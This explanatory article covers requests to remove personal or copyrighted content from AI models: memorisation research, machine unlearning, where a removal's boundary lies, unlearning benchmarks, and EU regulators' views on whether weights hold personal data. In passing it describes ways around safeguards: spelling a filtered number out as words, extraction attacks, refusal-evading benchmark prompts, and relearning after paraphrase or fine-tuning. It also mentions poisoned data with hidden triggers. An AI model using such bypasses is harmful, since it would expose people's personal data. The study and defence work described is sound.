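# Removal requests to AI models: who sets their boundary and how disputes are settled

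## What a removal request is and what it can reach

A removal request is a demand that an AI company take something out of a model or keep it out of the model's output. It can come from a private person, a copyright owner or a public authority. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot's maker to stop it from producing anything about her, or a film studio might want one of its characters removed from an image generator. A data protection authority might find that a company collected photographs of faces unlawfully and order it to delete the model it built from them.

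Removal requests can be hard to carry out because an AI product has several parts, and requesters rarely specify which one they mean.

### The parts of an AI system

Training data are the text, images or other material from which a company builds a model. During training, a computer goes through this material and adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, to make each next piece of the material slightly more probable. The finished model consists of these weights. When a user types a prompt, the computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks a token, and repeats. The resulting text is the output.

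People use an AI model through a system built around it. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a July 2025 meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, lists the user interface, the connection for outside developers, and the filters among the system's components. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the result and can block or alter it before the user sees it. Many systems can also search the web or an attached store of documents and add what they find to the prompt, so an output may repeat a page the model was never trained on.

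The woman might therefore want the pages that mention her removed from the training data, their influence removed from the weights, her name added to the filter's block list, or an old news story deleted from the document store. The studio could ask for the deletion of film stills, a new model trained without them, a filter that recognises the character in finished pictures, or the removal of reference images that the generator looks up. The authority has ordered the company to delete the weights, but could also order it to erase the photographs, block outputs that identify people, or empty a stored index of faces.

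The person who complains often cannot tell which part is at fault. In August 2026 a customer of an online pharmacy wrote to Fernando, a Spanish engineer, to demand her money back. Gemini Flash, a Google model, had given her his private mobile number as the pharmacy's. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports at least eight such calls and messages up to October, from people who wanted to buy a used mountain bike, have a car cleaned or get a laser treatment. One of them, a Russian cook looking for work, got the number from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Gizmodo (2026) reports that a software developer in Israel had similar trouble after Gemini gave out his number.

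Nobody has established why Fernando's number keeps coming up. Elia (2026), in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, gives two possible explanations. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a business. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are picking up numbers from web pages that link those numbers to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, thinks the model may be generating the number with no business record behind it, since models repeat some wrong answers more than others. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google also suggested a hallucination (a false output presented as fact) and that an ordinary search for the number found nothing.

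The remedy depends on whether Petrini or Hernández-Orallo is right. If Petrini is, the number is on a page somewhere, and a company could remove that page from a search index or a training set. If Hernández-Orallo is, there may be nothing to delete, and the practical remedy is to block the output. Petrini says Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number under European data protection law, and the wording of that request would be the same in either case.

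### Memorisation

Language models sometimes memorise personal details such as phone numbers, meaning that they can reproduce them exactly or nearly from their training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested this on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They gave an open model, Pythia-6.9b, the words that preceded each item in the original document and let it continue with the most probable token at every step. It reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. The smallest Pythia model they tested reproduced 2.7%, and memorisation increased with model size and length of training. The results show that a model's weights can store personal details. But these models are small by present standards, and few users would have the original surrounding text, so the results are weak evidence of how often a commercial chatbot would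 reveal such details.

A matching output does not prove memorisation either, because a capable model can complete a predictable sentence that was never in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training texts with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the training passages. It succeeded roughly a quarter as often on matched passages from outside the training data, which suggests that about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

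A model may have memorised a text even if nobody can get the model to produce it. Testing Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues found that for some passages, even a 10⁻²⁷ probability of generating the passage was too high to be explained by the text being predictable. No feasible number of attempts would produce such a passage. At the other extreme, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed certain copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights. Whether a memorised detail makes the weights themselves personal data is a separate legal dispute.

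### Removal and suppression

Removal means ending the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights, most reliably by retraining the model without that data. Suppression means making chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, whether or not the weights still encode it. Neither guarantees the other.

Suppose Fernando's phone number is in the training data, and the company deletes every page that contains it and trains a new model. The number then has no influence on the new weights. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the new model has still learned from other phone numbers what a phone number looks like, and may generate this one anyway. Retraining can make this less likely but cannot rule it out, and the same is true of a character like Spiderman.

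Suppose instead that the company leaves the weights alone and adds an output filter for that string of digits. Ordinary users stop seeing the number, but it is still stored in the weights. Someone who asks for the digits written out as words may get past the filter, and if the company publishes its weights for download, they won't include the filter. The filter's operator may also have to keep a copy of the number Fernando wants gone in order to recognise it.

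Suppression can also change the weights, through extra training that makes certain answers less likely. However, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) collects experiments in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a paraphrase, a question in another language, a little further training, or routine compression of the weights.

The right choice between filtering and retraining depends on the complaint. A filter does nothing for a woman who objects that a company used her data without her consent. Fernando wants his phone to stop ringing, and retraining would help him little because the new model could still make up his number. The researchers at the meeting that Gray and Smith summarised agreed that, as of July 2025, developers mostly relied on filters to suppress information and none routinely removed it from the weights.

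### Why a model is not a database

In a customer database, an engineer could delete the row containing Fernando's name and number without changing any other row. A model doesn't store facts in separate rows. Each training example slightly changes a great many weights, which are also shaped by a great many other examples, so nobody can point to the weights that hold one particular fact. Attempts to edit a fact out tend to disturb other things. One example from the 2025 meeting was that removing information about bioweapons may weaken a model on science in general, or even on essay writing.

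The training data are more like a database than the model is, because a company can search and delete from them before training starts. Deleting from them later does not change a model already trained on them. The search is also difficult, because people write the same address in many ways and scraped web text isn't organized by the person it concerns.

A model can infer information that no document states. Gray and Smith give the example of two sentences, one saying that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and the other that John's house is in Washington, DC. A model can combine them to place Lucy in Washington on Saturday. This is called latent information, and a search for documents that mention both Lucy and Washington would miss it.

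That leaves retraining from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model and unworkable for thousands of separate requests. A company could collect requests and handle them together at the next scheduled retraining. The researchers at the meeting doubted this would work well, partly because developers may prefer to update an existing model and seldom retrain from scratch.

### Machine unlearning

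Machine unlearning is the field that looks for a cheaper way to reach the same result. Its classical definition needs only a few symbols. Let D be the training set and F the forget set, the exact list of items whose influence has to go. What remains is R, that is, D without F. Write M(D) for the model that the company trained on everything. An unlearning method takes M(D) and F and returns a changed model M′, and it succeeds if

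M′ ≈ M(R),

where M(R) is a model trained from scratch on R alone. This is the retrained reference, the standard of comparison for the whole field. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for instance), so two runs on the same data give different weights. The strict definition for that reason compares the whole spread of models that each procedure could produce. Looser definitions allow a small distance between the two, and there are several ways to measure it.

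If Fernando's number also appears on a page outside F, the retrained reference may still output it, and a model that does the same has still unlearned F. Yoon and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another firm's model, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. To unlearn that material, the model must lose whatever part of the improvement the retrained reference lacks. A model that refuses to recite the other model's solutions but keeps the skill has not unlearned the material.

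Yoon and colleagues want the term "unlearning" kept for this case alone. Many methods published under that name instead lower the probability of certain answers, scramble the model's internal signals on a topic, overwrite one fact with another, train the model to say it does not know, or put a filter around it. Yoon and colleagues consider all of these useful, but they object that the goal in such work comes from a policy about what a system should not produce, and no list of training items settles what that policy should be. They would accept a broad use of the word with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided each came with its own stated guarantee. Usage remains loose, and Bogen and colleagues describe the field as now pursuing both removal and suppression under one name.

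The narrow sense is useful in practice because a person who hears that a company has "unlearned" her data can ask which items it put in F and what it compared the result with. Most requests never get as far as specifying F. The authority in the opening example could at least list the photographs, but the woman and the studio have named only a subject, which somebody else would have to turn into a list.

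### The legal footing of each request

In the European Union the woman can rely on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must erase data about her without undue delay if it no longer needs the data for their original purpose, if it used them unlawfully, if another law requires erasure, or if it collected them through an online service offered to a child. It must also erase them if she withdraws the consent on which it relied and it has no other legal ground, or if she objects and it has no overriding reason to continue. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about her request. The right does not apply where the use is necessary for freedom of expression and information, legal duties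 and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. The article does not mention AI models. Machine learning researchers often read it as covering them, but Bogen and colleagues call that reading very much open to debate.

The studio relies on copyright, which gives it the exclusive right to copy its work and to make new works from it. Copyright covers expression, such as the character as drawn, but not the underlying idea. In the United States, courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to the original, and they have no formula for deciding this. The defence of fair use may also excuse some copying, so the studio's claim may be valid for only some of the pictures it objects to.

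A regulator has powers set by statute and can order a company to delete particular records or the whole model built from them. Deleting the model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement, avoids having to find particular data in the weights, but it also removes everything else the model could do.

An engineer can't tell from these rules which documents, facts or outputs a given request covers. The company that received the request is usually the first to define that boundary. This leaves open who should define it and who prevails when the requester disagrees. The training data, weights and filters are mostly on the company's machines, which also raises the question of who else can check that it did what it promised.

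## Why a concept does not come with a boundary

Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to make a model "forget Stephen King" could refer to the facts of the novelist's life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of works based on them, such as film adaptations. One company could say it had complied after deleting the novels from its training data but keeping the film reviews, and another could say so after blocking King's name in every output without changing its training data.

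The request doesn't settle which of them is right. The argument that no technical fact settles it either has three steps:

1. Many different forget sets, and many different output rules, fit the same name.
2. No technical measure of similarity picks one of them out as correct.
3. So somebody has to choose, and the choice is one of policy: it depends on what the removal is for and on who should bear its costs.

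### One name, many boundaries

Even a single fact has unclear boundaries. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must remove "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the system can still say this, a user who knows where the tower is can work out the removed fact. Otherwise, the company has to find every other statement that implies it, and removing those statements also removes a good deal of French geography and politics.

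Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks whether unlearning Joe Biden includes unlearning the colour of Biden's cat. Liu expects more basic facts to be harder to isolate, because more of the model's knowledge depends on them. A car accident in Palo Alto is easier to isolate than the name of the president, which is easier to isolate than the fact that the sun rises every day.

People who request a removal can seldom list everything they want removed. Liu notes that an artist who wants a style removed can send samples, but not every picture of theirs on the internet or every adaptation by someone else. A newspaper can name its articles but not all the places that quote them. For a person who wants her photographs removed, Bogen and colleagues ask whether the forget set should include only pictures of her alone, or also family photos, or also pictures with her in the background. *Generative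 Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that a person can appear through a voice, an alias or a relationship to someone else, and lists specifying such boundaries as an open problem.

### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

A boundary is under-inclusive if it leaves out material that would defeat the purpose of the removal if kept, and over-inclusive if it includes material that the purpose gives no reason to remove.

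Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how a company could delete too little or too much. It could delete every copyrighted picture of him it can find, but that would probably leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, from which a model can still learn what he looks like. It could instead delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. This might work, but it would ruin the model for most other purposes.

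There is no comfortable middle point between removing a studio's film stills from the training data and making the model unable to draw the character. For example, a parent's photo of a child in the character's costume falls outside the first request because the photo isn't a film still, but the second request covers it and thousands of similar photos.

Something close to this happened with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. The training set contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs of him, from Disney World for example. When given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a picture that Bogen and colleagues think a court could find too similar to Disney's character. They show only one picture, which is evidence that this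 can happen but doesn't indicate how often.

Disney could ask for the holiday photographs to be removed too, even though the photographers had licensed them. That still might not be enough. Bogen and colleagues expect that reliably keeping a model from drawing Mickey Mouse could mean also removing other cartoon mice and rodents, which infringe nobody's rights.

### Why measuring similarity does not help

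An engineer could try to avoid these judgements by computing how close every other item is to the studio's pictures and removing whatever is close enough. Software can measure closeness by counting shared words or pixels, or by turning each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with related content get similar lists.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to rank Wikipedia articles by their closeness to a given topic. For Agent Orange, the herbicide the US military sprayed in Vietnam, the closest article was about a music album of that name. The next was about a food dye, and the article on the military's other herbicides came third. Most rankings made better sense. When paid volunteers compared two articles, one close to the topic and one distant, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time.

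Even a perfect ranking would only put items in order, without showing where to stop. The nearest neighbours of the 2001 anthrax attacks included an article on the man whom the FBI blamed for them and one on the anthrax bacterium. A request to remove the attacks might reasonably cover the first but leave the second, which vets and doctors need. Rinberg and colleagues write that they "sidestep" the questions of what a concept is and how to measure distance between concepts. In their framework, a concept is whatever a yes-or-no classifier labels as belonging to it, and the user has to supply the classifier.

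Things can also be similar in different ways. A costume photo resembles a film still in colour and shape, but not in who made it or why. Bogen and colleagues note that in copyright, copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work and not with another. Some researchers store facts as a network of linked statements and remove everything connected to the target. Yoon and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide how far along the links the removal should go, and the training data do not determine that.

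Learning the boundary from examples runs into the same difficulty. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) observe in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that an incomplete set of examples does not uniquely specify the concept behind it. For example, ten pictures of Spiderman could stand for Spiderman, superheroes or men in masks.

### Who chooses, and on what grounds

Yoon and colleagues call the removal of an exact forget set a dataset-defined goal, and a rule about what the model should or should not do a policy-defined one. A photo agency that wants 4,000 numbered files taken out of a training set has made a dataset-defined request, while "Forget Stephen King" is policy-defined. A policy-defined request is difficult partly because the items are hard to find, but even a company with a flawless search tool would still have to decide what to search for.

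A system that restricts help with bomb-making could refuse only step-by-step instructions, or also the chemistry behind them. Bogen and colleagues note that a high school chemistry course teaches enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of that material would probably go too far. A chemistry teacher and a police officer could agree on every fact about how the model works and still disagree about where to stop, because they weigh the loss of a lesson against the risk of an attack differently.

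The requester and the company also have to agree on what kind of forgetting the requester is owed. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, distinguish never having known something (or losing it without trace) from forgetting it imperfectly and from knowing it but not acting on it. A patient who never agreed to the use of her medical records has a claim to complete forgetting. Someone who only wants a chatbot to stop bringing up an old bankruptcy might be content with a model that retains the information but doesn't mention it. Aslam and colleagues argue that it is currently unclear whether available methods match what affected people want.

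Some recent methods make the choice of scope explicit. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) attributes failures of earlier methods to an unspecified scope and proposes stating it. Its method generates the model's training answers using a written instruction with a blank for the topic to unlearn. Someone still has to fill in the blank, and entering "Stephen King" would leave the scope unclear.

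Some boundaries are still better than others. Any boundary meant to cover King's books should include the full text of his novels and exclude a soup recipe. Bogen and colleagues also accept that some training data, such as intimate images published without consent or the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are plausible targets for removal in themselves. People can give reasons for and against including the cases in between, but those reasons concern the purposes and drawbacks of removal.

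### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a studio asks an image company to keep a character out of its outputs, and the company adds an output filter. Reviewers sort 1,000 outputs by hand. They find 20 exact copies of the studio's pictures, 50 close variants (for example, the same character in a new pose) and 130 pictures that share only a theme, such as masked heroes on rooftops. The other 800 are unrelated. The filter blocks 48 outputs, made up of 18 exact copies, 20 close variants and 10 pictures that share only a theme.

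| Boundary | Outputs inside | Inside and blocked | Share caught | Wrongly blocked, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: exact copies only | 20 | 18 | 90% | 30 (63%) |
| Middle: also close variants | 70 | 38 | 54% | 10 (21%) |
| Wide: also the shared theme | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0 (0%) |

The filter and the pictures are the same in every row. With the narrow boundary, the company can report that it caught 90% of the pictures it should have blocked, but 30 of its 48 blocks are over-blocking, meaning they removed content outside the boundary that should have stayed available. With the wide boundary, it blocked nothing wrongly but missed three quarters of what the studio wanted removed. A company that advertised "90% caught, no wrongful blocks" would be combining figures from different rows.

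If the filter stays the same, widening the boundary cannot increase the number of wrongly blocked items, because items only move from outside to inside. Widening does not always lower the share caught, but it does here because this filter is much worse at recognising variants and themes than exact copies.

### Does the retrained reference fix the boundary?

One could reply that the retrained reference makes this judgement unnecessary. On this view, the right result is whatever a model trained without the forget set F can and cannot do, so nobody has to rule on costume photos or the Eiffel Tower.

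This is a good reply for requests defined by a dataset, and it handles the hard case of an ability that a model gained from data it should not have had, like the mathematical skill learned from another firm's model. The same holds for poisoned data, which someone plants in a training set to make the model misbehave, often in response to a hidden cue. A model trained without the poisoned data lacks the behaviour it caused, so a properly unlearned model should lack it too. However, Yoon and colleagues report that existing methods often fail to remove the behaviour, even when the forget set consists entirely of poisoned items.

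For a concept, choosing F is the whole difficulty. Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals that researchers have both called unlearning. What they call untraining is the classical goal of matching a model trained without F, here the items that the requester has supplied. Unlearning, in their sense, replaces F with F\*, all the items in the training set D that express the concept, and so aims at

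M′ ≈ M(D without F\*).

Untraining and unlearning can require very different changes to a model. Suppose an artist sends in twenty pictures that the model has not memorised, and the training set holds thousands more in the same style. A model trained without the twenty would be nearly identical to the existing one, so untraining them requires little or no change, while unlearning the style would require a large one. But to assemble F\*, the company must already know which pictures belong to the style. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible in practice. They also set aside very general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, because these may come from so many different examples that no natural F\* exists.

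*From Domains to Instances* (2026) describes the same gap using two forget sets: a "real" one, which holds only verbatim training samples, and an "ideal" one, which adds everything with the same meaning. It still treats retraining without the real set as the most feasible standard. CommonCanvas illustrates that standard for Mickey Mouse, since it was trained without the unlicensed pictures but can still draw him.

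The reference can also be hard to obtain once F is settled. Liu points out that a large language model that has never seen Wikipedia is unlikely to exist, and wonders what a model without the relevant facts should take Biden to be, if not a politician. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that unlearning methods that use only the forget set cannot reliably reach the reference. The researchers trained copies of the same model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The copies diverged, and their drop in accuracy on a mathematics test differed by over 20% depending on the order. The paper also proves that, in a simplified linear model, the gap between copies eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so they cannot all match one reference.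 Methods that also use the retained data, or that prepare for deletion during training, may do better.

### Does a legal test fix it?

A court can set a boundary in a way an engineer can't, because its ruling binds the parties whether or not they think the boundary is natural. But the judge has then chosen the boundary, as one would expect if the concept doesn't come with one. The objection would be stronger if the company could use a legal test to find the boundary before anyone sued.

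The first obstacle to drawing a boundary around a name like Stephen King's is that different laws cover different things. Copyright can protect his prose but not the facts of his life, while data protection law covers information about him but not his plots. A filter also cannot simply apply copyright's test of substantial similarity. Bogen and colleagues warn that a technique that suppresses pictures resembling one copyrighted image of Mickey Mouse may fail for another image of him. Whether a picture is fair use also depends partly on what the user does with it, and an image generator usually has no information about that.

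### Does a benchmark fix it?

Researchers compare unlearning methods using benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A company could adopt one and treat everything its questions cover as inside the boundary. That boundary would at least be public and the same for every company.

Research teams built the four best-known benchmarks, and each drew a different line:

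- **TOFU**, from Pratyush Maini and colleagues, covers facts about book authors who do not exist. The team had GPT-4 invent their profiles, trained a model on them, and tests it with questions about these authors.
- **MUSE**, from Weijia Shi and colleagues, uses news articles and Harry Potter texts. Both the wording and the facts are inside, as is any statistical sign that the text was in the training data.
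- **RWKU**, from Zhuoran Jin and colleagues, covers what a model knows about prominent people. Its probes include fill-in-the-blank questions and prompts designed to get around a refusal.
- **WMDP**, from Nathaniel Li and colleagues, covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, in the form of multiple-choice questions. The biology part has 1,273 of them.

If a novelist's lawyers had written MUSE, they might have left out the facts, which copyright doesn't protect, but the facts would have mattered most if the concern had been the novelist's privacy. A benchmark's makers have to decide what to include before the benchmark can apply that decision consistently.

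Whoever removes a concept also has to choose what the model should keep, known as the retain set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that this set "defines the effective forget set". Their benchmark, SUITE, tries to set a detailed boundary for four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts for each topic, and the team checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. The retain questions start with closely related facts. For example, the model should forget how long after lift-off the Challenger broke up but keep the year of the shuttle's first flight. These decisions are sensible, but another team could have included the shuttle's whole history in what the model should forget.

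SUITE shows that unlearning methods can miss such a boundary badly, removing knowledge outside it while leaving knowledge inside it. Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the disaster from a small Llama model using an older, less detailed question set. The original model had correctly answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle itself, which was outside the boundary. After unlearning, it answered between 0% and 16% correctly, depending on the method. With one method, RMU, the model got none of these questions right, but when the researchers described a fact and asked which event it belonged to, it could still identify the disaster for every fact.

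Training on SUITE's own questions, which spell out both sides of the boundary, raised overall accuracy on the material to keep for five of the six methods and lowered it by one percentage point for the sixth. The method with the heaviest losses improved from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. An explicit boundary is therefore useful to an engineer, regardless of who sets it.

Rinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern with hazardous biology. They tested eight versions of a Llama model, each of which had unlearned the subject by a different method, on about 353,000 questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had written the questions from Wikipedia articles at varying distances from the WMDP topics. Accuracy fell most on the nearest articles and, for nearly all methods, recovered with distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on general knowledge had shown very little loss.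 The models also did much better on close neighbours of the WMDP questions than on the questions themselves, which suggests that the methods had partly suppressed particular phrasings. The WMDP score alone could therefore make a model seem to have lost more of the subject than it had.

Other work from 2026 also finds that the damage is concentrated near the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning most changes the retained items whose internal representations are most similar to those of the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting text in three layers around the forget set. The damage shrank with each layer outward for every combination of model and method. It also varied with the choice of forget set. Across 100 forget sets, with one model and one method, the largest effect was 2.15 times the smallest. *Confess What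 You Know* (2026) attributes some failures to a mismatch between the forget set and what the model has memorised, which can occur even when the list suits the requester.

Whether a loss near the target counts as damage depends on where the boundary is drawn. If a model that has unlearned anthrax also gets worse at questions about vaccines, a medical school would call that a side effect, while an official worried about biological weapons might accept it or even want it. Rinberg and colleagues therefore decline to define a good result in general and leave that to whoever uses the benchmark.

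## Whether a model holds data about a person

The right to erasure covers personal data, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. When a woman asks a company to remove her from a model, her rights therefore depend on whether the weights contain personal data, a question that doesn't arise for the film studio. If they do, she has rights over the model itself. Otherwise, she can still make demands about the training data and what the chatbot tells people, but data protection law doesn't entitle her to have the weights changed.

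European authorities differ on whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded later that year that it depends on the model. The French authority, CNIL, considers that large language models generally contain personal data.

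### Hamburg: the weights hold no personal data

The Hamburg DPA's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts with how a model processes text. Software splits the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores numbers that make "ller" more likely after "Mü" than "he", which would produce "Mühe" (effort), but it does not store the sentence itself.

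The legal part of the argument is about the word "relating". The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, although they look meaningless, because their function is to identify one device or car and, through it, a person. Hamburg argues that tokens and the weights connecting them have no such function. For example, "ller" often follows "Mü" in German, but this pattern contains no information about a particular Mia Müller.

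People have nevertheless extracted personal details from models. Hamburg's data protection authority replies that a model's output may match a real person's details by coincidence, and that the EU's Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. An extraction attack takes expertise and time, checking the result requires access to the training data, and getting around a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

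On this view, a company does not process personal data by storing a language model on its server. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, another company may still use it lawfully. If a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure for the chatbot's input and output, but not for the model's weights.

The token argument seems too broad, because it would also apply to text files. A text file is a series of codes, none of which is about anyone, yet a file that reads "Mia Müller has lied" contains a statement about her. The argument from effort is better, but the effort required differs between models. Subramani and colleagues, for instance, extracted contact details from Pythia-6.9b with little effort. Soon after the Hamburg paper appeared, the Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position, in which the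 prompt is the means of identification and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it has to be decided for each application.

Hamburg's paper cites the Danish authority, which had taken a similar view and compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated conclusions. Another German authority, Baden-Württemberg's, took a different view in October 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority considers that numbers encoding data can identify a person, so providers must assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output.

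### The EDPB: it depends on the model

The Irish authority asked the EDPB to settle the matter, and in December 2024 the EDPB adopted its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Board considers that some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice, can never count as anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and authorities must judge case by case.

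For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into its training:

- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone obtains the data by querying it, whether or not they intended to.

The Board sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood. Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. An output filter makes it less likely that queries will reveal personal data, but it may do nothing to prevent someone from extracting the data directly from the model.

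Under this test, not every memorised item is personal data that a person could get erased. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can memorise passages that no feasible number of prompts would bring out. One of these could be about a private person. The test applies more readily to the contact details from Pythia-6.9b, since the model's weights are public and the method used to extract the details was simple.

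The EDPB also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must document how it chose its sources, what it did to limit memorisation, and how it tested the model. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the authority can't confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. So a company can't answer an erasure request just by asserting that models don't store data.

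The EDPB's opinion is the main point of reference in late 2026. In it, the EDPB asks authorities to take "utmost account" of its considerations, so they have little room to apply Hamburg's general rule. That rule also fits poorly with a Munich court's later finding, in a copyright case, that weights can contain copies of works. Hamburg's conclusion about outputs is still useful because a person can rely on it without first proving anything about the weights.

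### CNIL: large language models generally do

CNIL (2025) announced recommendations in July 2025 and reminded readers that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorise data. The CNIL's more specific *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), dated 5 January, treats large language models built from public sources as generally containing extractable personal data, especially about public figures. This is compatible with the EDPB's position, since CNIL applies the same test and expects most such models to fail it.

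A model can fail that test because it has memorised data about a president, even if it has memorised nothing about the woman making the request. Whether the model holds data about her is therefore a separate question for CNIL. CNIL is also working with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners on PANAME, a project to build software that assesses whether a model processes personal data.

### A new definition that the member states rejected

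In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, including to the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if another organisation had such means. White & Case (2026), a law firm, connects the proposal to a September 2025 judgment, EDPS v SRB, in which the Court of Justice made the status of data depend on whether the recipient could identify the person. An earlier judgment, Breyer, had led companies to treat far more data as personal.

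The Commission's wording could have helped a firm that runs someone else's model and has no other records about the people in it. It would probably have been less help to the maker of a chatbot that answers questions about people by name.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, by Lexie White, reports that member states had opposed the change since February, with support from the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Council would instead add rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace the details that identify people. A September draft would have treated such data as not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual (Tar,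 *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only then, so the current definition continues to apply.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an earlier draft of its position from June, covers sensitive data, such as health information, that a developer took in by accident. A developer who found such data in a model would have to remove them. If removal meant re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. If this wording becomes law, EU legislation will imply that a model can hold personal data, which Hamburg denies.

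Another change concerns whether a company may use personal data for AI. *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group of the lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the Council's text would make almost any such use lawful. The text does refer to the existing right to object. If noyb is right, fewer people could demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful, and more would have to rely on an objection.

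### Answering a request, step by step

CNIL's guidance is the most detailed account of what a company should do when it receives a removal request. The company should first tell the requester whether it thinks the request covers the training data, the model or both. Otherwise, she might get confirmation that her data are gone without realising that the company deleted them only from a dataset.

The company then has to look for her data. To help it search the training data, she might supply a username, a photograph or the addresses of web pages that mention her. A developer that has indexed its scraped pages by address can look up those pages even when the dataset is too large to search by keyword. CNIL suggests that the developer check the model by asking her for prompts she thinks reveal her data. If she has a copy of the training text about her, she can give the model the beginning and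 see whether it produces the rest.

CNIL also recommends that the developer have its own procedure for querying the model with carefully chosen prompts. If the developer still has the training data, it can search there for the person's data and then test whether the model has memorised them. If it has deleted the training data, it can work from the kinds of data it used.

The company should then tell the requester the result and give her examples of any outputs that contain her data. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, CNIL wants the company to tell her so. If the company still has the training data and finds her data there, it should confirm that it used her data for training and that the model may have stored it.

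### Memorised, invented or looked up

A model's output about a person does not show where the information came from. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a particular teacher was dismissed in 2019. The model may have memorised a news report, made the dismissal up, or taken it from a web search it had just run.

The company can begin by repeating the prompt with web search and document retrieval switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search results or the document store and should be dealt with there. CNIL warns that people may mistake such results for the contents of the model and so contact the wrong organisation. For instance, if a school has connected its own staff files to a chatbot, a teacher who wants information removed should ask the school, which added the files, rather than the chatbot's maker.

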